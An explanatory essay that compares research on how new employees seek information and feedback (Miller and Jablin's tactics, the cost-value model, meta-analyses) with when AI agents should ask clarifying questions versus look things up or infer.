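# How new employees ask questions, and what it teaches about when AI agents should ask

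## What is newcomer information seeking, and why compare an AI agent to a new employee?

Newcomer information seeking is whatever a person does in the first months of a job or role to find out about the task, the role, the people around them and their own standing. A newcomer may be highly skilled but not yet know how the firm does things. Organizational psychologists have studied the subject for more than thirty years. AI companies have recently begun to describe their products as new employees, so this research may also help settle when an AI agent should stop and ask.

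Suppose an experienced financial analyst joins a retailer, and in the first week a manager writes, "Send the quarterly report to the team." The analyst has produced dozens of quarterly reports, but this retailer's financial year begins in February, so its first quarter isn't January to March. The manager also belongs to two teams, and one shares documents by email while the other uses a chat channel. Now suppose the manager sends the same sentence to an AI agent with access to the firm's files, mail and chat. The agent can produce a report in minutes, but like the analyst, it hasn't been told when the financial year begins, which team the manager means, or how that team shares documents.

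The analyst and the agent have roughly the same options. Each can ask the manager, find last quarter's report and copy its recipients, send something and see who complains, or guess. For the analyst, though, asking has the drawback of showing the manager what the analyst does not know.

### From what firms do to what newcomers do

Newcomer information seeking is part of a wider process that researchers call organizational socialization, in which a person acquires the social knowledge and skills a role demands and settles in as a member of the organization. In *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, Van Maanen and Schein (1977) developed a theory of this process from the firm's side, and much later work started from it. A firm can bring in recruits as a group or one at a time, train them on the job or apart from it, and give them an experienced predecessor to follow or leave them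 to work out the role alone. Moring counts six such choices in the theory in *Newcomer information seeking*, a review of the field. Researchers call these choices socialization tactics. Van Maanen and Schein expected some combinations of tactics to lead people to accept a role as they find it, and others to lead people to remake it.

In this picture, the recruit does little except respond. Critics made that complaint through the 1990s, and it had a practical basis. A firm gives recruits the information it considers relevant, but as Miller and Jablin pointed out in 1991, that information may be of the wrong kind, there may be too little of it, or recruits may not yet know enough to use it. Someone has to fill the gap, and usually only the newcomer knows it exists. Researchers therefore turned to studying what newcomers do for themselves, especially how they look for information.

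The older view did not disappear. Kammeyer-Mueller and Wanberg (2003) describe theories that still differed in emphasis, with some stressing the newcomer's own knowledge and initiative, some the firm's tactics, and some contact with bosses and coworkers. A meta-analysis, *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007), pooled 70 samples of newcomers and found support for a model that includes both the firm's tactics and the newcomer's information seeking. In that model, both affect how clear the role is, how capable the newcomer feels, and how far colleagues accept them. Those three in turn affect satisfaction, commitment, performance and whether people leave. Because this is path modelling, it shows that the pattern fits the data but cannot prove that asking more questions makes anyone better at a job. The two sides also influence each other. Saks and Ashforth, whom Moring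 quotes, concluded that what newcomers do depends partly on what organizations do to them. For example, a firm that assigns a recruit a mentor gives them someone to ask.

### What a newcomer needs to know

"Information" covers a lot, and the kinds differ in how easily a person can ask for them. In 1995 Morrison drew up a list of seven, which Waters, in *Faculty Socialization into the Advising Role*, sets out with definitions. Four of them matter most for the analyst with the report:

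- Technical information is about how to carry out the task, such as how to pull sales figures from this firm's database.
- Referent information is about what the role requires. Is the analyst supposed to check the figures, or does the controller do that?
- Appraisal information is about how others judge one's work, for instance whether the manager thought the last report was any good.
- Social information is about other people and how one stands with them, such as whether the colleague who designed the template will resent a change to it.

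The remaining kinds concern the organization at large: its culture (normative), its structure, procedures and products (organizational), and who holds power in it (political).

Newcomers seek different kinds of information in different ways. For *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, Morrison (1993) surveyed 205 new accountants and found that they asked directly mainly for technical information and learned most other information by watching.

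Studies disagree about which of the seven kinds of information are most useful, and no ranking is likely to hold for every job. Morrison's 1995 survey covered 117 business-school graduates six months after graduation. They rated appraisal and referent information the most useful. They ranked organizational information rather low, though they received more of it than any other kind. Waters asked college teachers who also advise students about the same seven kinds and got 221 usable replies. These teachers rated organizational information the most useful and appraisal information the least. They had been advising at their colleges for 11 years on average, so they were looking back a long way, and a good part of advising is knowing the college's rules.

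The two surveys do agree that people received more information about structure and procedures than about anything else. On Waters's scale, which ran from 2 to 10, the amount received scored 7.06 for organizational information and 3.96 for appraisal information. Employers seem to provide the information that is easy to write down. Waters also interviewed 19 of the teachers, 15 of whom had attended training sessions on advising. Nearly half of the 19 said that their responsibilities had not always been clear, or never had been.

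### Agents and incomplete instructions

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The model alone only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness first assembles a context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens (fragments of text) that go into the model when it generates a reply. For the quarterly report, the context would hold the manager's message, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request to use a tool, such as a mailbox search. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model responds again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request.

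A clarifying question is another possible output in this cycle, a request to the user for information or a decision that the task needs. Whether the agent can pause for an answer in the middle of a task depends on the harness. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had to give their agents a special tool for asking a simulated user questions in *LHAW*, a study of how agents cope when instructions leave things out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in *Scaling Managed Agents* that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. So when an agent fails to ask, the cause may be the model or a harness that gave it no good way to ask.

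The manager's message is an underspecified task, one whose instructions omit or blur something needed to do it as intended. Pu and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They call a task underspecified when an agent cannot complete it without the missing information, and ambiguous when it has several readings that each lead to a complete answer. In an office, the two categories overlap. "Quarterly" has two readings at the retailer, and either one yields a complete report, but the manager wants only one of those reports.

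Pu and colleagues sort the missing information into four kinds, based on how agents went wrong on 33 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a test that takes place in a simulated software firm. The examples are theirs.

| What is missing | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? |
| Constraint | The rules, limits or thresholds to apply | "List top customers." By revenue, or by number? |
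| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one, and where is it? |
| Context | Background that people in the firm take for granted | "Send the report to the team." Which team? By email or chat? |

These categories overlap. The retailer's definition of "quarter" could count as a missing constraint, since it sets a range of dates, or as missing context, since it is company jargon.

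Not every gap does damage, either. To find out which ones do, Pu and colleagues deleted one or two pieces from complete instructions and ran agents several times on what was left. They made 233 of these tasks for the simulated firm. The agents failed every time on 146, had results that varied from run to run on 54, and reliably worked out what was missing on 15. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks, much as "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users" once the ages are gone. An agent that receives the shorter request cannot tell that anything is missing. These proportions do not describe ordinary office requests, because the method deliberately favoured pieces that looked important and hard to guess.

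In the same work, making a detail vague could be worse than deleting it. When the instructions contained a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas they had a better chance of noticing that something was missing when the detail was deleted. "The team" is vague in the same way.

Two of the newcomer's seven kinds of information have no counterpart among the agent's four. Goal, constraint, input and context cover how to do the work, what people expect of it, and a good deal of culture and procedure, but not how one is judged or how one stands with others. This is partly because the agent's list was drawn from failed tasks, so it contains only what tasks need. Agents do get appraisal information, but without asking for it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature that lets a developer write down what a good result looks like.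 A separate grader then checks each attempt and returns what needs to change.

### What the comparison assumes

The comparison is already common, though people draw different lessons from it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to treat Claude like a "brilliant but new employee" who does not yet know how their firm does things. It suggests showing the instructions to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, developers should expect the model to be confused too. The lesson here is that the manager should explain more.

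Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the new employee to make nearly the opposite point. An airline's customer-service system might instruct Claude not to discuss the weather. Anthropic reasons that a new employee given this instruction would assume the manager had a sensible motive, perhaps to avoid seeming to predict delays, and would comply without asking. It also tells Claude to ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity", but leaves it to judgment which cases those are.

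Bakal (2026) makes the strongest claim in *Knowledge Activation*, calling the parallel between agents and new engineers "structural, not metaphorical". Both arrive with general skill but no knowledge of the firm's conventions. They guess, break a rule nobody told them about, get corrected by a senior engineer, and then run into the next unknown rule. An engineer goes through this over weeks or months, and an agent within a single session. This account is plausible, but Bakal's evidence is a survey of 67 Yahoo engineers about how much they gained once the firm had packaged its knowledge for agents. They reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. That suggests local knowledge was in short supply, but it doesn't show whether agents and new engineers go wrong in the same way.

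In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had in their chats and documents over five months. They interviewed 17 of the people who worked with it, and several compared it, unprompted, to a "talkative intern", a "failing apprentice" or a new hire. The agent was capable, but it missed what insiders took for granted. It cited old, speculative notes as if they were settled policy, and it tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs because it mistook seniority for involvement. These are the kinds of errors a newcomer makes, though interviews with 17 people cannot show how common they were.

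An AI agent can read faster than any new employee. *Hivemind* (2026) describes how AI assistants now search company wikis, code, project trackers and chat in response to a single query, but still largely lack access to the tacit knowledge that passes between people. Even after reading everything in writing, an agent shares a problem with the new employee, because somebody would have to tell it most of what it still doesn't know.

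An agent's skills are also unusually uneven. One of the people Qadri and colleagues interviewed observed that agents do some things very well and others very badly, and that one person seldom combines such extremes. A manager who sees a new employee handle a hard debugging problem can reasonably trust them to write a simple email to the team, but can't make the same inference about an agent.

Unlike an agent, the analyst has a career and a reputation at stake and can feel foolish. Researchers call the loss of standing that a person expects from asking a question its face cost. An agent has no face cost, so it has no reason to hide its ignorance. But the same stakes also make people careful, and an analyst who sends the wrong figures to the wrong team will remember it for years. Qadri and colleagues point out that accountability at work presumes people who feel shame and care about their reputations.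 The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* makes a related objection to Anthropic's comparisons with human professionals, that an AI model has no licence to lose and no liability to bear. Without these stakes, an agent is freer to ask, but it also has less reason not to guess. Agents lack knowledge as newcomers do, but they don't fear looking ignorant. How much the newcomer research can teach about agents therefore depends a good deal on which of its findings come from missing knowledge and which come from that fear.

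An employer can also use a paragraph of instructions to set whether an agent acts or holds back when a request is unclear. A manager can encourage a shy new employee to speak up, but can't settle the matter with written instructions. Anthropic offers developers two sample instructions for cases where the user's intent is unclear. One is to infer the most useful action and proceed, using tools to find missing details. The other is to hold off and offer information and recommendations instead.

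One instance of Claude can also direct others, and under Anthropic's constitution it then acts as a user or employer towards them. An agent being directed may have nobody to ask except another copy of the same model, which has the same gaps in its knowledge. In some designs, the directing agent asks the questions instead. In a writing product that Anthropic describes, it asks the customer any follow-up questions before handing the drafting to other agents.

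Memory is the difference that is changing fastest. The analyst asks once what "the team" means and remembers the answer, but an agent's new session starts blank by default. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* borrows Anthropic's comparison to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Without memory, an agent remains a newcomer, and the manager may have to answer the same question every quarter. In May 2026, however, Anthropic announced a process that reviews an agent's past sessions and keeps useful lessons, including preferences shared by a whole team, and can pool them across agents. The manager's one answer about the team could then reach every agent that uses those lessons, while an answer given to the analyst usually reaches only the analyst.

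## How do newcomers find out what they need to know, and what do agents do instead?

An employee who lacks information can often get it without asking anyone. *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry* (Miller and Jablin, 1991) describes seven tactics that newcomers use, only one of which is a plain question. The paper is theoretical and offers a model of how newcomers choose a tactic, with propositions about when they use each one.

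### Seven tactics, and how people choose

Harrison (2014), in *“What’s It Supposed to Be?” … “Cooked”*, a thesis about contestants on a television cooking show, explains each tactic in turn. Suppose the analyst at the retailer wants to know when the financial year begins. Any of the seven might work:

- An overt question goes straight to the manager: "When does our financial year start?" Newcomers often do this when they are comfortable with both the person and the subject.
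- An indirect question is a hint, or a remark that invites correction, such as "I suppose the first quarter ends in March." It lets both people save face.
- Using a third party means asking a coworker instead of the manager, perhaps because the manager is away or hard to approach. Newcomers also do it to check something they have already heard.
- Testing limits means doing something that other people have to respond to. The analyst could send out figures for January to March and see whether anyone objects. One version is to break a rule on purpose to learn how much insiders care about it.
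- Disguising conversations means passing a question off as small talk. The analyst steers a chat over lunch towards the finance team's busiest month, and the coworker doesn't realize that the analyst wants to know something.
- Observing means watching particular things that people do, such as how a colleague dates a report, and perhaps copying them.
- Surveillance is less targeted. The newcomer keeps an eye on what goes on and makes sense of it later in the light of earlier jobs. An analyst who sees the finance team working late throughout January may work out that the year ends then.

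In Miller and Jablin's model, newcomers seek more information when they are less certain about what the job requires, and they seek less as they learn. How openly they look is affected by social cost, which is what a person expects to lose socially by seeking information. Much of that cost is loss of face. An analyst on easy terms with the manager will simply ask, while one who asked the same thing last week may prefer to hint or to search through old reports. The model also allows for the available sources, the kind of information, the newcomer's personality and the setting. With so many influences, it can accommodate almost any single choice, so useful tests look for patterns across many people.

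The less open tactics also have drawbacks. Moring points out that observing works only if a newcomer can get near the right people, including some who do the same tasks. A newcomer who doesn't discuss what they saw may also misread it. For example, they may see colleagues working late in January and not realize that the reason is a stocktake.

### What the tests found

Morrison surveyed new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs to test a simpler distinction, between asking and watching. The accountants asked mainly for technical information and relied on watching for most other things. Supervisors were their main source of information about technical matters, role demands and their own performance, while peers were their main source of information about norms and social matters. So they seem to have judged how well they were doing mostly by watching their supervisors.

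We would expect this if social cost matters. Few people mind a new accountant asking how the software works, but "Am I doing all right?" may get an unwelcome answer. The reason could also be that norms and relationships are easier to watch than to put into words, and a survey of this kind can't separate the two explanations.

The patterns also stayed stable over the six months. If falling uncertainty changed how people look for information, the mix of asking and watching should have shifted as the accountants settled in. The kind of information seems to have mattered more than time in the job. Morrison also found that information seeking was linked to satisfaction, performance and intentions to leave the firm, though here too the survey doesn't establish which causes which. For example, newcomers who are happy in a job may find it easier to talk to people.

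Miller later tested a longer list of tactics in *An experimental study of newcomers' information seeking behaviors during organizational entry* (1996) and found five distinct ones rather than seven: overt questions, indirect questions, third parties, testing and observing. Disguised conversations and surveillance were no longer separate tactics, perhaps because a disguised question is hard to tell apart from a hint, and surveillance from observing. Pringle, in *How do new employees learn workplace norms and organizational culture?*, gives an example of each tactic from a former office job and also treats surveillance and observation as one.

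Miller's experiment gave more support to the 1991 model's explanation of how newcomers choose tactics than to its list of tactics. People's use of the tactics varied with the social cost of seeking the information, as the model proposed, but also with the type of information, its source and the newcomer's department.

### Does seeking information help newcomers?

It seems to help a little, but the effect gets harder to find once researchers account for what the firm does. Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2024), in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, updated the 2007 meta-analysis, *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, with 183 studies and found somewhat larger correlations:

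| Information seeking and... | 2007 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by colleagues | .16 | .25 |
| Clarity about the role | .17 | .23 |
| Confidence in doing the job | .14 | .19 |

Even the largest of these correlations, .25, is modest, because it means one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

Bauer and colleagues then put seven possible influences into a single statistical model, including support from mentors and other insiders, the firm's socialization tactics, and proactive personality (a general tendency to take the initiative). All three remained linked to acceptance, role clarity and confidence. Information seeking remained linked only to acceptance, and only weakly (.11). One plausible reason is that a newcomer with a good mentor hears much of what they need without looking for it. Another is that people who take the initiative ask more questions but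 also do other useful things, so their questions can seem more important than they are when those other things aren't measured.

*The effects of newcomer proactive behaviours on socialization outcomes* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 45 samples with 11,508 people and reached a more encouraging result, that proactive behaviour generally helps newcomers settle in. According to Bauer and colleagues, seeking information and feedback had its stronger links in that analysis with role clarity and mastery of the job, the two links that disappeared in the later model. Zhao and colleagues compared newcomers' behaviours with one another, while Bauer and colleagues also took account of what the firm and its mentors did. Even among the behaviours, the best predictor of five of the seven outcomes was positive framing, a habit of seeing one's situation in a favourable light.

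*Sculptures or Sculptors?*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies, also found that the firm's tactics and newcomers' own efforts both matter. The firm's tactics had the larger effect, though newcomers' efforts mattered relatively more in recent studies. Another paper, *Information‐seeking behaviour*, described the role of information seeking in socialization as still ambiguous after more than three decades of research.

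None of this makes a strong case for encouraging agents to ask. The only link that remained in the 2024 model was with acceptance by colleagues, and agents don't ask questions to fit in, so their questions have to be justified by whether the answers improve the work. In the meta-analyses, what an organization provides seems to matter more than how hard the newcomer looks for information. If that carries over to agents, it is a reason for managers to explain more at the start.

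### How the tactics map onto agents

Agents do, or could do, something similar to most of the seven tactics. In the table below, a close fit means the agent does much the same thing for much the same purpose. A loose fit means the resemblance is partial, and a broken fit means the newcomer's reason for using the tactic doesn't apply to agents.

| Newcomer's tactic | Nearest agent behaviour | Fit | Why |
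|---|---|---|---|
| Overt question | Calling a tool that puts a clarifying question to the user | Close | Both go to the person who should know, and both have to wait for an answer |
| Indirect question | Stating an assumption in a progress message and letting the user correct it | Loose | Both invite a correction without demanding one, but the agent has no reason to hint |
| Third party | Asking one of the user's coworkers, or another agent | Close for a person, loose for an agent | A coworker may know what the user knows, but a copy of the same model often has the same gaps |
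| Testing limits | Trying an action and reading the result | Loose | The newcomer learns from people's reactions, the agent mostly from software |
| Disguising conversations | Slipping a question into small talk with staff | Broken | The disguise protects the asker's standing, and the agent has none to protect |
| Observing | Reading files, past tickets and old messages | Close | Both learn from what others have done, though the agent sees only what left a record |
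| Surveillance | Following channels over time and keeping notes between sessions | Loose | It depends on memory, and an agent's reach can far exceed one person's |

Some human newcomers, like agents, have had to rely on reading files instead of watching people. Woo, Endacott and Myers (2022) interviewed 30 people who began jobs remotely between February and November 2020. They asked overt and targeted questions, used digital repositories and organized small talk online. Some arranged to meet coworkers in person without the firm's approval.

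The same interviews revealed unintentional limit testing, which is easy to recognize in agents. An agent does this when it guesses wrongly about an unwritten rule, as the workplace agent that kept tagging a vice-president did. A person would probably have noticed the reaction to the first tag. An agent learns from such a mistake only if it receives somebody's response and can remember the lesson.

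Agents can also find things out by asking around. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built to document a data table, starting with only the table's name and columns. It had the company's formal hierarchy but no record of who talked to whom. After each answer from an employee, the agent rewrote its description of the table, scored it out of ten and listed what was missing. It then decided whether to continue with the same person or try another. It started with junior staff, to avoid burdening their superiors. When someone mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent moved that colleague to the top of its list of people to ask.

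A low score keeps the agent looking for information, as uncertainty does for newcomers in Miller and Jablin's model. The scoring instructions prohibited guesswork and required a lower score if the description's author admitted to guessing. The agent recovered everything about the table in 94.9% of 864 simulations, and it could do so without reaching the one specialist. The employees were also language models, so the result shows that referrals can lead an agent to scattered knowledge, but not how real junior staff would respond to the questioning. They might tire of it. The simulations involved more than 300,000 interactions, or about 350 each, though that count includes the agent's own reasoning steps.

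*Want to Learn How Things Really Work at Your New Job?* (Waikar, 2021) describes research which found that people of all ranks look to low-level peers to learn an organization's norms. People lower in the hierarchy tend to have more helpful insights into those norms, so a junior colleague may be the best person to ask about them as well as the easiest.

### Saving face and sparing the user

The two main forces in the model are uncertainty, which makes people want to find out, and the fear of showing it, which makes them hint, watch or try someone else. An agent has no such fear. If its designers copied the model and set the social cost to zero, the agent would ask its user about everything it was unsure of. The burden of asking would then fall on the user, who would soon stop answering.

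An agent therefore needs another reason to prefer a quieter tactic, and the obvious one is to save the user trouble. A newcomer's choice depends partly on how foolish a question sounds, so an embarrassed analyst might spend an hour searching old emails for something the manager could have said in five seconds. An agent's choice should depend on where the answer is and how much trouble it would be for the user to supply it. The start of the financial year is almost certainly written down somewhere, so the agent should look it up. Which team the manager meant may not be written down, and in that case the agent should ask, however basic the question sounds.

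The accountants' habits are therefore a poor guide for agents. The accountants mostly watched for signs of how well they were doing, and nobody knows how much of this was because they were embarrassed to ask. An agent can ask directly whether the last report was good.

Part of the human motive for asking indirectly also applies to agents, because an indirect question can protect the other person's face as well as the asker's. Suppose the manager's instructions contradict each other, and the agent points this out in a channel the whole team reads. The agent has no standing to lose, but the manager does, and a private message would have avoided the problem. Sparing one person can also burden another. The agent that Zuin and colleagues built protects senior staff by questioning junior staff first, and junior staff may find it harder to say they are too busy.

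### Should an agent ever be covert?

Moring notes that in several of these tactics, the person with the information does not know that anyone is seeking it. This is mostly harmless among people, and a new employee who keeps quiet and watches for the first week is usually behaving well. But an agent acts on its user's behalf, and the user can correct or stop it only if they know what it is doing.

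Disguised conversation is the easiest tactic to rule out for agents. A person can be excused for using it to avoid embarrassment, but an agent doesn't have that excuse. The tactic can be useful, since staff asked directly about working hours may recite the official policy, whereas a casual chat would reveal that everyone stays until seven. But the agent could openly ask a junior coworker what people really do. And once employees learn that an agent's small talk may hide a question, they have reason to be guarded whenever it talks to them. The agent that Zuin and colleagues designed greets each employee to establish rapport before it asks anything, which seems fine because it doesn't disguise the question that follows.

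An agent shouldn't break a rule on purpose to see who reacts, either. In Pringle's example of testing limits, an office coordinator deliberately doesn't log an employee's request for time off. The coordinator learns from the reaction, but the employee may lose the holiday.

Surveillance is harder to judge, because much of it is ordinary reading. Pringle counts looking at past employees' time-off forms as observation, and few people would expect a newcomer to announce doing so. Agents can observe on a larger scale. A new employee overhears what happens nearby, while an agent with access to the firm's mail and chat can search years of messages that people wrote only for one another.

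An agent can be more open than a person about how it finds things out. Harrison left observing and surveillance out of the analysis of the cooking show because they are silent, and judging what contestants intended would have required interviewing them. With an agent, the harness runs every search, so it can record each file and message the agent opens. The agent can also tell the user where it found something, for instance that it took the February start date from last year's accounts.

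This openness deals with most of the worry about the user, provided the agent reads only what the task needs. It does less for coworkers, who may not know that the agent is reading their messages and never see the record. The agent can check a quarter's dates in the finance calendar without intruding on anyone. It would be intrusive to search private messages to find out whether the colleague who designed the report template would resent a change, even though a newcomer might learn the same thing from casual conversation. If the change is important enough to check, the agent can suggest that the manager talk to the colleague.

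## Why do people hold back from asking?

An employee who doesn't ask a question they need answered has usually decided, more or less consciously, that the drawbacks of asking outweigh the value of the answer. *Feedback as an individual resource* (Ashford and Cummings, 1983) set out the standard version of this idea, and Ashford developed it in a 1986 study. Both papers are about feedback seeking, which is seeking information about how well one is doing. Ashford and Cummings treated feedback as something employees seek out themselves, despite the drawbacks of doing so, whereas earlier researchers had mostly thought of it as something supervisors give.

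### The cost-value model

As a simple inequality, the model is that a person asks when

**V > E + F + I**

- V is the value of the answer to the person asking. It may settle a doubt, or let them correct their work before it counts against them.
- E is the effort cost, the time and trouble of finding the right person and putting the question.
- F is the face cost, the expected embarrassment or loss of standing.
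- I is the inference cost, the work of interpreting the reply and the harm to be expected from getting it wrong.

Suppose the analyst at the retailer wants to know whether the manager liked the last report. In made-up points, knowing is worth 6. Going to the manager's office counts 1 point against asking, and looking insecure counts 4. The reply may well be "Yes, fine", which could be praise or mild disappointment, so the effort of interpreting it counts another 2. The points against asking total 7, so the analyst says nothing. With a friendlier manager, looking insecure might count only 2, which would lower the total to 5, and the analyst would ask.

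All four terms are the asker's own estimates. An analyst who overestimates how much face they would lose by asking will stay silent even if the manager would have welcomed the question. Whether people do overestimate this is a separate matter.

The inequality leaves out the threat to a person's ego, which later researchers added. *Reflections on the looking glass*, a review of two decades of research by Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle, sorts the motives for seeking feedback into three: reaching a goal, protecting one's ego and protecting one's image. Face cost falls under image. Ego is a separate motive because being told that the report was poor hurts even when nobody else hears it.

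An AI agent loses no face by asking, and most of the effort falls on the user, so it needs a different rule from a new employee's for when to ask. It still has to interpret the answer, since an agent that asks which team the manager meant may be told "the usual one".

### Why watching looks cheaper

Employees can seek feedback by inquiry (asking directly) or monitoring (watching and interpreting cues). Kahmann and Mulder (2011) quote Ashford and Cummings's definition of feedback as a "subset of information available to individuals in their work environment". This includes a formal review, a frown in a meeting, or a missing invitation to the next one. By this definition, an office is full of feedback that employees can pick up without admitting a doubt. Monitoring therefore carries almost no risk of losing face, and it seems to take little effort because they are in the office anyway.

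New employees who watch for cues instead of asking risk less embarrassment, but they tend to have to guess more. If a manager says nothing about a report, the manager may be satisfied, or busy, or may not have opened it. A direct question would usually show which is true, while more watching often just adds another cue that is equally hard to interpret.

People also read cues to suit themselves. *How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) proposes a framework for future research with four motives that may shape how people seek feedback. People want to assess themselves accurately and to improve, but they also want to think well of themselves and to confirm what they already believe. A confident analyst can take a manager's silence as approval and an anxious one can take it as a bad sign, whereas a plain answer leaves less room for either reading.

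Ashford found that people, whatever their experience, gave most weight to cues from the company and their supervisors, and much less to peers and their own observations. Yet earlier studies had found that the company was the least available source of feedback and the self the most, so people put most weight on a source they seldom hear from. More experienced managers appeared to have learned to emphasize negative feedback over positive, especially from superiors. These managers also paid more attention to what peers did than to what they said when the peers had something negative to convey. If managers learn these habits with experience, monitoring probably misleads newcomers the most.

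An agent that reads old messages to find out how its work was received has the same difficulty. It might find that nobody replied to last quarter's report and record that the format was fine. The manager may have spent an hour fixing the format without mentioning it.

### An experiment on face cost

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether someone kept quiet out of embarrassment or because they had no need to ask. Ashford and Northcraft (1992), in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, found a way to separate the two. They had 67 psychology students play a manager answering ten memos on a computer. After each memo, students could request a paragraph of feedback on their choice. Some students worked in a private cubicle. Others sat between two observers, with a large screen behind them showing everything on the computer except the feedback, so the observers could see that a student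 had asked but not what the answer was. Ashford and Northcraft told some of the observed students that the observers were judging what kind of person they were, and told the rest that the observers were not evaluating them.

Students working in private asked for feedback an average of 6.5 times out of ten. Those with observers who weren't judging them asked 4.8 times, and those who thought they were being judged asked 3.8 times. Asking took the same effort in every condition, and no busy colleague had to answer. Students who were watched felt more nervous about asking, and this nervousness statistically accounted for much of the effect of being watched. They were no more anxious about the task itself, so they probably didn't skip the feedback just to finish a stressful exercise sooner.

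The experiment also tested whether people ask more when asking is normal. Before starting, some students saw that a "typical" earlier participant had requested feedback nine times, while others saw that the participant had requested it once. Those who saw the high figure asked 6.5 times on average, and those who saw the low figure asked 2.7 times. This difference was larger than the one the audience made, but the audience still had an effect. Among students who saw the high figure, requests fell from 7.9 in private to 5.5 under evaluation.

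Each combination of conditions had only about seven students, and they spent half an hour among strangers. An analyst works with the same manager for years, so embarrassment could matter more, or it could matter less once they know each other. Still, Ashford and Northcraft assigned the audience at random, so this is some of the clearest evidence that the risk of losing face changes behaviour.

### What the pooled studies show

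Most of the other evidence comes from surveys. Anseel and colleagues searched for studies from 1983 to 2011 and pooled 69 articles. They kept only measures of how often people sought feedback at work or in a close simulation of it, and left out studies that asked people what they would do in an imagined situation. Sample sizes range from 492 people for the link between seeking feedback and socializing to 4,462 for the link between seeking feedback and wanting to learn.

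The table gives their main correlations, corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires. A positive number means that people with more of the quality on the left tended to seek more feedback. Each column is based on different studies, so the overall figure isn't an average of the other two.

| Linked with feedback seeking | Overall | Inquiry | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived value of feedback | .44 | .29 | .37 |
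| Perceived cost of seeking it | −.17 | −.25 | −.01 |
| Time in the organization | −.19 | −.19 | −.21 |
| Time in the job | −.15 | −.22 | −.20 |
| Age | −.13 | −.12 | −.23 |
| Transformational leadership | .33 | | |
| Quality of relationship with the supervisor | .17 | .43 | −.02 |
| Uncertainty about rewards | −.12 | −.18 | −.09 |
| Unclear role | .00 | −.02 | .04 |
| Job performance | .07 | .13 | −.03 |

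Value has the strongest link, but for asking alone, cost (−.25) matters nearly as much as value (.29). The overall figure for cost is misleadingly weak because it combines asking with watching, and people who see a high cost ask less but watch just as much. Under the cost-value model, we would expect this pattern if the main cost is losing face. Anseel and colleagues marked their hypothesis about cost as unsupported because the overall link varied so much that it could be positive in some settings. They still concluded that the model held up, and the separate figures for asking and watching justify that conclusion.

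These figures are mostly self-reported, and someone who seldom asks may explain it afterwards by saying that asking has drawbacks. In *An Integrated Model of Feedback Seeking Behavior*, VandeWalle, Ganesan and colleagues surveyed 310 salespeople and found that leaders' behaviour was related to how much value and what drawbacks feedback seemed to have, and that perceived value was related to seeking it. These findings are consistent with the model, but they are also correlations.

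### Why people ask less as time goes on

People tend to seek less feedback the longer they have been in an organization or a job, but the link is modest. Time in the organization accounts for under 4% of the variation in how much feedback they seek.

In this model, employees may ask less as they gain experience either because answers are worth less to someone who already knows the job, or because questions are more embarrassing for someone who ought to know it by now. Ashford and Northcraft make the second argument from the newcomer's side. Observers expect a newcomer to be uncertain, so they should infer little about that person from a question. On this view, new employees can ask with less embarrassment, but only for a time.

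The pooled figures fit the first explanation, loss of value, better. Asking and watching decline by about the same amount with time in the organization (−.19 for inquiry and −.21 for monitoring), and watching declines more than asking with age. A loss of value would reduce both. If growing embarrassment were the main reason, people should ask less over time but keep watching, since watching doesn't risk embarrassment. However, each figure comes from only four to six samples, which mostly compare newer staff with older staff instead of following the same people. Embarrassment may still matter for particular questions. Three years in, the analyst may no longer need to know when the financial year begins, but if it never came up, it would now be awkward to ask.

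The decline may also be too slow to show in six months, which would explain why the habits of Morrison's accountants stayed the same.

### Uncertain people do not seek more feedback

Anseel and colleagues found that people who were more uncertain tended to seek slightly less feedback (a correlation of −.12). They had expected the opposite, because the usual explanation is that people seek feedback to reduce uncertainty. But the correlation comes from only three studies with 651 people, and it varied enough to be positive in some settings. It also covers only uncertainty about whether good work leads to rewards such as promotion.

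The correlation between having an unclear role and seeking feedback matters more for the analyst. An unclear role means doubts about what the job involves and what others expect. Across nine studies with 1,546 people, the correlation was .00, so employees who were unsure what their job required sought no more feedback than those who were sure.

Anseel and colleagues suggest that a survey taken at one moment could hide a real effect. Suppose two analysts are equally confused in January. One asks a lot of questions and understands the job by March, while the other asks nothing and is still confused. A survey in March would link asking with clarity, even though confusion prompted the questions. Studies that follow people over time could show whether confusion came first, but Anseel and colleagues had too few of them.

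Uncertainty may also make asking harder. A person who doesn't know what the job requires may not know whom to ask, or may fear that the question will show how lost they are. Uncertainty correlates somewhat more negatively with asking than with watching, which would fit this explanation, but the difference is too small to rely on. Either way, a manager can't assume that a new employee who asks nothing has understood.

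### Does seeking feedback improve performance?

The pooled correlation between seeking feedback and job performance was .07, close to zero, though many researchers had taken it as settled that seeking feedback improves performance. Ashford and Black had already found in 1996 that newcomers who sought feedback did no better, and were no more satisfied, than those who didn't.

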